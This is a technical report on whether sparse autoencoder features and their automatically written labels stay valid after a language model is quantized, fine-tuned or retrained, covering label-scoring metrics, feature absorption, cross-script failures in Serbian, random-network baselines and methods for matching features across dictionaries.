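# Do labelled features survive model updates? Sparse autoencoder features, retrained models and documentation

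## What is a labelled feature, and what would it mean for it to survive an update?

A large language model converts text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is typically thousands of numbers long. Activations hold a great deal of information about the model's computation, but the raw numbers are hard for people to interpret, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that makes activations easier to read by breaking each one into a few components, called features, from a large fixed dictionary. A person or another model then gives each feature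 a short label, such as "chess terminology".

Developers frequently change their models by compressing, fine-tuning or eventually replacing them, and a label written for one version may not describe the next. This matters to anyone who uses labelled features to monitor a model or wants to include them in the technical documentation that regulators expect developers to keep current. Whether a label survives an update depends on what it is attached to and what counts as survival.

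### Concepts as directions

Work on SAEs rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. A direction is a vector with as many entries as the activation, and the more of that vector an activation contains, the more strongly the concept is present. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) collects the usual evidence. A model's vector for "men" minus its vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen", and this shared difference can be read as gender. A simple classifier that reads activations, called a probe, can also often recover a property such as whether the output will be in French.

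Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer a possible reason why models represent concepts linearly. Using a simplified mathematical model of language, they show that the goal of predicting the next token and the solutions that gradient descent (the standard training procedure) tends to reach together favour linear representations. They confirmed some of the theory's predictions on the language model LLaMA-2. The linear hypothesis is still an approximation. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) notes that some representations are not perfectly linear, though many high-level concepts come close.

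The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a 2024 theorem showing that, under specific conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them. This is mildly encouraging, but the direction may still differ between models, and most updates are meant to change the outputs.

Many neurons (single units of the network) respond to several unrelated concepts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the likely cause as superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons and so encodes each feature as a combination of neurons. The SAE is used to find these combinations.

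### How a sparse autoencoder works

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, write out the standard form. Let $x$ be an activation of $d$ numbers and let $n$, usually much larger than $d$, be the number of features in the dictionary. The encoder computes a strength for every feature:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

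Each of the $n$ rows of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ works as a template. The encoder subtracts a constant vector from the activation, multiplies the result by the template number by number, sums the products and adds an offset. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. A feature is active on a token when its entry in $z$ is above zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

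Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, so the rebuilt activation is a constant plus a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second adds up the feature strengths, so that activity costs something. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate. As Shu and colleagues explain, a high value loses information, while a low value leaves many features active at once and makes them harder to interpret.

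The penalty has a side effect: it pulls every strength towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Gao and colleagues therefore drop it and use a rule called TopK,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$$

which keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The loss then needs only its first term, and the researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ until it comes out right. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) has a plain description of the result: the SAE selects $K$ vectors out of $n$ and rebuilds the input from their weighted sum.

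In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on three layers of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each activation has 2,048 numbers, and each dictionary has 1,048,576 features, of which at most 100 are active on any token. The dictionaries fail to reconstruct 12.6% of the variation in activations at layer 4, 25.1% at layer 30 and 7.6% at layer 46. The missing part can matter more than a reader would expect from such percentages. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with a 16-million-feature SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Evidence that features survive an update therefore applies only to the part of the computation that the dictionary captures.

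SAEs are also less central to the field than they were. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components, has moved over the past year towards research that could help safety work within about 18 months. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turn an activation into a paragraph of text without using a dictionary of features. Researchers still publish large labelled dictionaries, partly because people can file, search and later recheck a numbered list of features.

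### From activation to label

Training an SAE produces numbered features without labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used pipeline for labelling them. They run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and its SAE and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, mark the tokens on which the feature is active, and prompt a second language model (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) to describe what the excerpts have in common. One feature was active in excerpts such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and in a sentence on the term "regression". The second model described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal. Another model then tests the description by using it to sort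 texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Writing labels for a million features this way costs about $200.

A feature's label depends on which excerpts the labelling model is given. The simplest method is to use the texts on which the feature is most strongly active, but Paulo and colleagues found that this yields crisp labels that describe the strongest cases and miss much of the rest. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths can produce labels too broad to mean much. Zhuo and colleagues combine five of the strongest excerpts with five random ones. They also give the labelling model, GPT-5.5, the layer number and the ten tokens that the feature's decoder direction most promotes and most suppresses. The model returns a phrase of two to six words with a confidence rating, or the single word "Uninterpretable".

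The pipeline then stores the phrase against the feature's index, its position in the dictionary. The index is arbitrary, because reordering the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and the rows of the encoder to match, does not change the SAE's reconstructions. Two training runs can therefore learn the same dictionary but number its features differently, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) points out. To identify a feature that promotes words about reputation, Paulo and colleagues have to specify the SAE as well as the index: feature 157 of the 131,000-feature SAE for layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, in the version with 51 features active on average.

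Tatsat and Shater (2026) likewise specify a feature by model, SAE source and index in *Beyond the Black Box*, a Barclays paper on AI agents that shares its main title with the survey above. Their tables list feature 10,969 of Gemma 3 27B at both layer 53 and layer 40, each time with a label about passwords. These are two features from two dictionaries, and nothing in the SAE loss makes the same index refer to the same feature in both. Tatsat and Shater also warn that feature identities may drift with the model checkpoint and the SAE recipe, and they treat their labels as anchors for interpretation, not definitive names.

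### Kinds of update

An "update" can be anything from rounding a model's weights to replacing the model entirely. The updates below are listed from those that keep the most of the old model to those that keep the least.

| Update | What the developer does | What remains of the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization and pruning | Stores the weights at lower precision, or removes some of them | Nearly everything, with small errors |
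| Fine-tuning and post-training | Trains the existing weights further on a narrower task, or turns a base model into an assistant | The starting weights, usually moved a short way |
| Continued pretraining | Resumes general training on a large body of new text | The starting weights, possibly moved a long way |
| New run of the same recipe | Trains again from a new random starting point (seed) | The architecture and data, none of the weights |
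| New architecture | Designs and trains a different model | Perhaps some of the data |

The updates are ordered by how much of the old model they keep, but features may not change in the same order. Aggressive pruning may well damage them more than a light fine-tune. Every update up to and including continued pretraining modifies the old model, so the five-hundredth number in a new activation can be traced to the five-hundredth number in an old one. A new training run produces a model with a separate coordinate system. If the architecture is also new, its activations may not have the same length as the old ones, and then old and new directions cannot be compared without first building a translation between the two spaces.

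### Four senses of survival

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Claims that a feature survived an update are ambiguous in the same way, and people use "survived" in at least four senses.

A feature may keep its decoder direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

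$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when directions $u$ and $v$ coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Researchers pick a threshold and count everything above it as a match; Gerasimov and colleagues use 0.7. The measure needs no text, only the two dictionaries, but it does need a shared coordinate system.

A feature may also survive in the sense that it still activates on the same inputs. To test this, researchers can run the same texts through both models and compare the tokens on which the old and new features are active. This works even if the models have different architectures, provided their tokens can be lined up.

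A feature also has an effect on the model's output, which can be measured by adding some of the decoder direction to the activation, or subtracting it, and recording which tokens become more or less likely. Shu and colleagues describe a substitute that takes less computation, which is to multiply the decoder direction by the model's output vocabulary matrix and list the highest-scoring words. This skips the layers between the feature and the output, so it can miss a change that an update made there.

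Inputs and effects need separate checks because some features are easy to describe by only one of them. The reputation feature of Paulo and colleagues has an obvious effect, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Zhuo and colleagues begin labels for such features with "Say" to distinguish them from labels for what a text is about.

Finally, the old label may still predict when the feature is active. To test this, a judge reads the label and a mixture of texts and predicts which texts activate the feature in the new model. The score is the number of correct answers. This is the most direct test for documentation, since the label is what people read. However, labels contain errors even before an update, so the test is limited by how accurate the label was originally.

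An update can change some of these and leave others the same, as an invented example shows. Suppose feature 4,127, at layer 20 of a medical chatbot, is labelled "medication dosages". It is active on phrases like "400 mg twice daily", and adding its direction makes "mg" and "tablets" more likely. The developer then fine-tunes the chatbot to stop giving dosage advice, and an auditor applies the old SAE to the new model. The direction is the same because it comes from the old SAE. The feature is still active on the same phrases, and the label predicts them as well as before. But the later layers have changed, and adding the direction now makes "pharmacist" more likely. An alarm that uses the feature to detect talk of dosages would still work, but a record stating that the feature makes the chatbot quote doses would be false.

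Suppose instead that the developer continues pretraining on farming manuals. The feature still promotes units of measurement, but it has also become active on "20 kg per hectare", so the label now leaves out much of its activity. Or suppose the developer retrains the chatbot from scratch, with a new SAE, and feature 88,310 is active on the same phrases as the old 4,127 and has the same effect. The old feature would then count as lost if we directly compared directions, but as having survived if we compared the inputs that activate each feature.

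A label can also keep scoring well after the feature it described has changed. For example, the old dictionary might have a single feature for tablets and injections, while the new one has a separate feature for each. If the non-activating texts are random web pages, the old label will score very well on the new injection feature, because such pages hardly ever mention doses of any kind. But the injection feature no longer activates on any of the tablet phrases that activated the old feature.

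### Three sources of change

Suppose a team trains one SAE on the old model and another on the new one, labels both dictionaries, and finds that half the labels have no counterpart. The difference could come from the model, the dictionary or the labels, since the team replaced all three, so it doesn't show that the update changed half of the model's features.

An SAE's dictionary can vary between training runs even if the model stays the same. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. Many features appeared in almost every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. Any comparison that trains a fresh SAE on the updated model is subject to this variation, and researchers can't tell how much of the apparent change it explains without a second SAE on the old model.

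Labels vary even when the model and dictionary stay the same. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, shows descriptions by GPT-4o-mini by default and also offers ones by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tatsat and Shater's tables list feature 106,054 in layer 23 of GPT-OSS 20B twice, once as "legal and formal language" and once as "legal / formal policy language". The difference wouldn't matter to a human reader, but a program that compares strings would count it as a change.

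A new labelling method can change a label's wording further. *SAGE* (2025) proposes and tests labels over repeated rounds instead of requesting a label once, because one-pass labels often go untested and miss features with several distinct triggers. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to write the label from the feature's decoder direction, without using texts that activate the feature.

Separating changes in the model, the dictionary and the labels takes controls. Keeping the old SAE frozen and feeding it the new model's activations removes the variation between dictionaries, but misses any feature that the update created. Training a second SAE on the unchanged model shows how much dictionaries differ without an update, and labelling an unchanged feature twice shows how much labels differ. One could also track neurons instead of SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language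 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a model's MLP blocks (the part of each layer that processes every token separately) are as sparse a set of features as an SAE provides. A neuron is part of the model and keeps its index through fine-tuning, so any change in when it is active comes from the model. However, a model trained from scratch has new neurons, and their numbering is as arbitrary as that of a new dictionary.

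## How accurate is a feature's label before the model changes?

A label's score after an update is hard to interpret without its score from the same test on the old model. The studies below all examined labels or features on unchanged models. Most are relevant to the fourth sense of survival, whether a label still predicts when its feature is active. One measure also covers the feature's effect on output.

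### How researchers score labels

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three common tests. Detection is the sorting test from Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, in which a judge (another language model) uses the label to pick out the texts that activate the feature. Fuzzing also tests position. The judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens where the feature is active. In simulation, the judge predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Heap and colleagues mostly use fuzzing.

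A single score doesn't show what is wrong with a label. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore use four measures. For clarity, a language model writes new texts from the label alone, and the researchers compare the feature's strength on these texts with its strength on random ones:

$$\text{clarity} = \left| 2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1 \right|$$

Here $a_c$ is the feature's activation strength on a text written from the label, and $a_n$ is its strength on a random text. Clarity is 1 if every written text activates the feature more strongly than every random one, and 0 if the label is no help. One feature was active on the expression "under one's belt", but its label was just "belt". A model asked to write about belts will mostly write about trousers, which leaves the feature inactive, so clarity is low.

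Responsiveness applies the same formula to existing texts, which a judge has rated for whether they express the labelled concept. The "belt" label scores well on this measure because the texts that activate the feature contain the word. Purity measures whether the feature activates strongly only for the concept. A feature labelled "each" reacted strongly to that word but also to many unrelated ones, which lowered its purity.

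Faithfulness concerns output. The researchers set the feature to several strengths while the model continues a text, and a judge counts how often the concept appears. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations that contain the concept with the feature switched off, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any setting, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

Suppose 10% of continuations mention medication doses with the feature off and 40% do at the best setting. Faithfulness is then 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33. The measure can't detect features that suppress a concept.

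Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 random features from layer 20 of the open model Gemma 2 2B, using the labels on Neuronpedia and labels from their own improved prompt. The averages were:

| Labels | Features in dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
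| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

For a single feature, a clarity of 0.43 means a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random text about 72% of the time, ignoring ties. The larger dictionary does worse on every measure, probably because its features are more specific and harder to describe. A better prompt raised average clarity by 0.14 with the same model and dictionary, and a developer could easily mistake that gain for an effect of an update.

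Faithfulness scores are low throughout, and the better prompt hardly changes them. In a separate comparison, labels based on the tokens that a feature promotes scored higher on faithfulness than Neuronpedia's labels (0.29 against 0.21) but lower on clarity. A label written from activating texts is therefore weak evidence about what the feature does to the model's output, before or after an update.

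### Splitting and absorption

Some label errors come from how the SAE divides up concepts. In feature splitting, one concept is spread over several features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". The label "words starting with L" would be too broad for either. Such an error is fairly harmless, since anyone who looks at both features can correct the labels.

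Absorption is harder to notice. The same study examined a feature that seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.81. It activates on most of these words but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" activates instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction.

Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and both of length 1, and suppose the activation on "short" contains $s + w$. Two separate features would each need a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2. If the "short" feature instead has the direction $(s + w)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct the sum equally well by itself with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but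 absorption frees one of its $K$ places for another feature.

The model still had the information. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction before switching it off, the effect was no longer significant. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

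A labelling model given only activating excerpts cannot detect these exceptions. They also complicate comparisons across updates. If a new SAE trained on the updated model absorbs different words, the label will be wrong for different words, even if the model represents first letters as before.

### Other languages and other subjects

Labels can also fail across a whole language. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* using Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one into the other, so the alphabet can change without changing the language, wording or meaning. Karne took 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length for each. Native speakers checked the paraphrases. Karne recorded which features of Gemma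 3 27B were active on the last token of each text.

Texts with the same meaning activated fairly similar sets of features. Karne measured overlap as the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on either. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. When only the alphabet of a Serbian text changed, the overlap was 0.73.

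To test individual labels, Karne chose features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia label described a subject or meaning. Such a feature should also be active on the same sentence in Serbian. The table shows how often these features were inactive on the Serbian sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
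|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English, and on Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as on Latin script. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Serbian is much rarer than English or Russian in web text, and Karne suggests that features work best on the forms a model saw most in training. The study doesn't test that explanation directly.

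Karne concludes that features encode meaning across languages but that their labels overstate what the features detect. The claim about meaning holds for sets of features, but individual features do miss Serbian. The fault is therefore partly in the features, and a better labelling model would not remove that part. Labels from a second model, Gemini, gave nearly the same ratio between the alphabets.

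The size of the gap with English is also uncertain, because Karne selected features that were active on English and Russian, which favours those languages. Karne therefore treats the differences from Serbian as upper bounds. This selection doesn't bias the comparison between the two alphabets. Karne also checked 60 misses by hand. The label described the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the rest, the feature had been responding to something in the English and Russian versions that the label left out.

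A change of subject can affect a feature's accuracy as much as a change of language. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features of Gemma 2 that detect whether a question is answerable, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The best single features had an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with 0.9 for a probe trained on the raw activations.

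Results varied across other question sets. Several of the features did well on equations with a missing variable, and a few matched the probe on another set of passage questions, but they did badly on yes/no questions. On questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people, some features did well and the probe failed. At an earlier layer, the dictionary contained good features for three of the other sets, but the search on SQuAD had not found them. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other sets.

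Heindrich and colleagues did not test written labels, but their results imply that the label "unanswerable question" would describe the top SQuAD feature fairly well for passages and be misleading for yes/no questions. If a developer updates a model and moves it to a new subject or market at the same time, the old label may start to fail because of the move rather than the update. Running the new texts through the old model would separate the two causes.

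### Labels for random networks

A high score doesn't guarantee that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. In another they kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens), and in a third they used the model as it was before training. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

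For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. They were further apart in small models. Scores fell close to chance only when each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

This last control suggests that an SAE can find a feature for a word such as "papers" in an ordinary random network because the word still enters as the same vector each time. One such feature was labelled as the word "papers" in academic and legal contexts, which sounds like a learned concept. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, and some of these broader features still had accurate labels. Heap and colleagues ask researchers to run the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the model as a routine baseline, and to measure how abstract the features are. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained models.

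Studies of updates also need an untrained network as a baseline. Such a network can have a feature for the word "papers", so if one reappears after a developer retrains a model from scratch, that is poor evidence that a learned concept survived. Counting single-token features separately would help.

### Labelling the same feature again

Researchers can also measure how much a label depends on the examples used to write it. *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (Diwan, Harwath and Choi, 2026) does this for Qwen3-TTS, a model that reads text aloud in a voice copied from a short recording. Gemini labelled each feature from five clips that activated it and five that didn't. It then wrote two more labels, one from the same clips and one from ten separate clips. Each new label scored 1 if it meant the same as the first label, 0.5 if their meanings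 overlapped and 0 otherwise.

The average stability for 500 SAE features was 0.41. Random directions in the model's activations scored 0.32, and a judge choosing its verdicts at random would give 0.375, so a typical label was barely repeatable. Diwan and colleagues accepted a feature only if its stability was at least 0.5, held-out clips could be sorted by its label with at least 75% accuracy, and Gemini could usually spot a clip that didn't belong among those that activated it. Only 92 of the 500 features passed, compared with 17 of 500 random directions. Human listeners matched clips to labels with 64% accuracy for accepted features and 51% for rejected ones, where guessing gives 50%.

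These figures come from speech and from labels based on very few clips, so labels for text features may well be more consistent. The same procedure can easily be applied to text, though. Relabelling from the same examples measures the labelling model's inconsistency, while relabelling from new examples also includes the effect of which examples were chosen. Reporting the two separately would be better than averaging them, as Diwan and colleagues do.

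### Imperfect labels as hypotheses

An unreliable label can still suggest what to test. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that SAEs are best at finding concepts that researchers didn't know to look for. Suppose a feature labelled "surprise" is more active on news headlines that attract more clicks. Researchers can then mark which headlines express surprise and check whether those headlines attract more clicks, without using the feature again. This check can reveal if the label was wrong or the feature missed half of the surprising headlines.

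The argument doesn't extend to uses that rely on the feature itself. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that unreliability directly harms detection and steering (changing a model's output by adjusting a feature). They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than ones trained on raw activations. An auditor can reasonably use the label "medication dosages" to decide which prompts to try on an updated chatbot. If an alarm depends on that feature, the developer also needs to know how often the feature misses a dosage in each language patients use.

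## How are features matched, and do two dictionaries of one model agree?

Even an accurate label may not fit a new dictionary, because two SAEs trained on the same unchanged model can learn different features. Measuring how much they differ requires a rule for when two features count as the same.

### Measuring similarity

Researchers can compare two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model by computing the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in the first dictionary and every one in the second. This gives a table with a row for each feature in the first dictionary and a column for each feature in the second. This comparison tests survival in the first sense, sameness of direction.

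Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is 0.7 or more. Unrelated directions almost never reach that threshold. In the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested the threshold on real dictionaries in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. When they randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles between its own features but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary, no pair of features reached 0.7. However, a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so matched features may still point in noticeably different directions.

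For two different models, which have no common coordinate system, researchers can instead correlate the strengths of two features on the same texts. If $a_n$ and $b_n$ are their strengths on text $n$, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the averages over all texts, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_n (a_n - \bar{a})(b_n - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_n (a_n - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n (b_n - \bar{b})^2}}$$

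Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use this measure alongside cosine similarity, again with a threshold of 0.7. The measure concerns the second sense of survival, activation on the same inputs, and its result depends on which texts the researcher chooses. A feature for medication dosages and a feature for units of weight might correlate strongly on hospital notes but hardly at all on farming manuals.

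### Pairing the features

Researchers then need a rule for turning the table of similarities into pairs. Under the best-match rule, each feature in the first dictionary takes the most similar feature in the second, even if another feature has already taken it. The Hungarian algorithm instead gives every feature a partner of its own and finds the assignment with the highest total similarity. In this invented example, dictionaries A and B have three features each:

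| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| **A3** | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Best match pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, at 0.95 and 0.80, and A3 with B3, at 0.90. All three values are above the 0.7 threshold, so every feature of A has a match. The Hungarian algorithm can use B1 only once. Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total of 2.45, the highest of the six possible assignments. Swapping B1 and B2 would reduce the total to 2.00. A2 is therefore paired with B2 at 0.60, which is below the threshold, so only two of the three features match.

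The result also depends on which dictionary one starts from. The closest feature to B2 in A is A2, but their score of 0.60 is too low to count as a match, so only two of B's three features have a match in A.

The better matching method depends on the purpose. Suppose A1 responds to doses of tablets and A2 to doses of injections, while B1 responds to both. Best match pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, which correctly shows that B still covers both kinds of dose. One-to-one matching can pair only one of them with B1, correctly reflecting that B no longer separates the two. A developer who used best match to copy labels would give B1 two labels, each too narrow.

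Between SAEs of equal size, the choice of matching rule seems to matter little. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules on their GPT-2 dictionaries, 97.8% of the features that matched under either rule matched under both. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, likewise found that the Hungarian algorithm matches most features to their nearest neighbour. The rules are more likely to disagree if the new dictionary is much smaller than the old one, since several old features may then have the same nearest neighbour.

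The choice of summary figure matters more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three for each pair of SAEs: the average similarity between each feature and its best match, the share of features whose best match has a similarity above 0.7, and a stricter share that also requires the encoder's templates to match. Any of the three could be called "consistency", but they can differ widely for the same two SAEs.

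### How many features do two runs share?

Paulo and Belrose use the strict share. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on decoder directions and once on encoder templates, and count a feature as shared only if both runs give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. They first trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their seed but shared just 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was about 30%.

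Training more SAEs recovers the missing features slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Agreement was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more features active at once, and higher with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs that use ReLU with a sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did.

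Features without a counterpart can still have good labels. One feature in the first Pythia SAE was labelled as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the label scored 0.87 on detection. The algorithm paired it with a feature at a cosine of only 0.10, whose label described characters inside longer words, often in other languages. In a pair with a cosine of 0.97, by contrast, both labels described adverbs of frequency such as "often". Labels for widely shared features scored higher on average, but a high score for a single label is weak evidence that its feature would appear in another run.

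Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activation space, but that its features shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model uses. On this view, a feature may be missing after an update only because the new SAE divided the same space differently.

Paulo and Belrose also point out that starting SAEs from the same seed can inflate the agreement between them. Google DeepMind told them that it had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. An earlier study had successfully matched features between neighbouring layers of these models, and Paulo and Belrose think its results probably depend on the shared seed. A shared seed could also inflate agreement across a model update, so if a developer trains the old and new SAEs from one seed, the agreement between SAEs with different seeds is no longer a fair baseline.

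### Stable and unstable features

Two runs can't show whether an unmatched feature is rare in general or just happened to be missing once. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore estimated a probability for each feature. Their 96 TopK SAEs each have 16,384 features, of which 64 are active per token, and each was trained on a billion tokens at layer 7 of GPT-2. They choose one SAE as the anchor and look for its features in the other 95:

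$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7 \right\}$$

Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the anchor, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in the $k$-th other SAE. The term in the sum is 1 if the best match reaches 0.7 and 0 otherwise. A feature that reappears in 57 of the 95 SAEs therefore has a reappearance probability of 0.6.

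On average, a new run would contain a match for about 75% of the anchor's features. About 52% of the anchor's features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

Unstable features tend to respond to the surface form of words. One is labelled "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", and another's label describes words that start with "Div". Labels for stable features more often describe a word's meaning or its role in a sentence, such as reflexive pronouns or phrases like "so as to" that express purpose. Among labels with a detection score above 0.7, "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. Given 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy.

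This helps documentation, because concepts that matter to an auditor are more likely to resemble the stable features. But some stable features also respond to single words or to words that start with "L", and a safety-relevant concept could be rare enough that its feature is unstable.

Unstable features also contribute less to reconstruction. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable features and groups of unstable features four times as large. Removing the unstable features barely reduced the variance explained, while removing the stable ones reduced it much more. The same was true of next-token prediction when they fed the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2. Most of what the dictionary captures about the model's computation therefore depends on features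 that a new run would probably find again.

### Different features in the same subspace

A feature's absence from a new dictionary doesn't mean that its information is absent. Take three perpendicular directions $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, each of length 1, and suppose a second SAE learns these instead:

$$v_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2u_1 + 2u_2 - u_3), \quad v_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2u_1 - u_2 + 2u_3), \quad v_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-u_1 + 2u_2 + 2u_3)$$

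The new directions are also perpendicular and of length 1, and they span the same three-dimensional space. But the cosine between any $u$ and any $v$ is either 0.67 or −0.33, so none of the features match at a threshold of 0.7.

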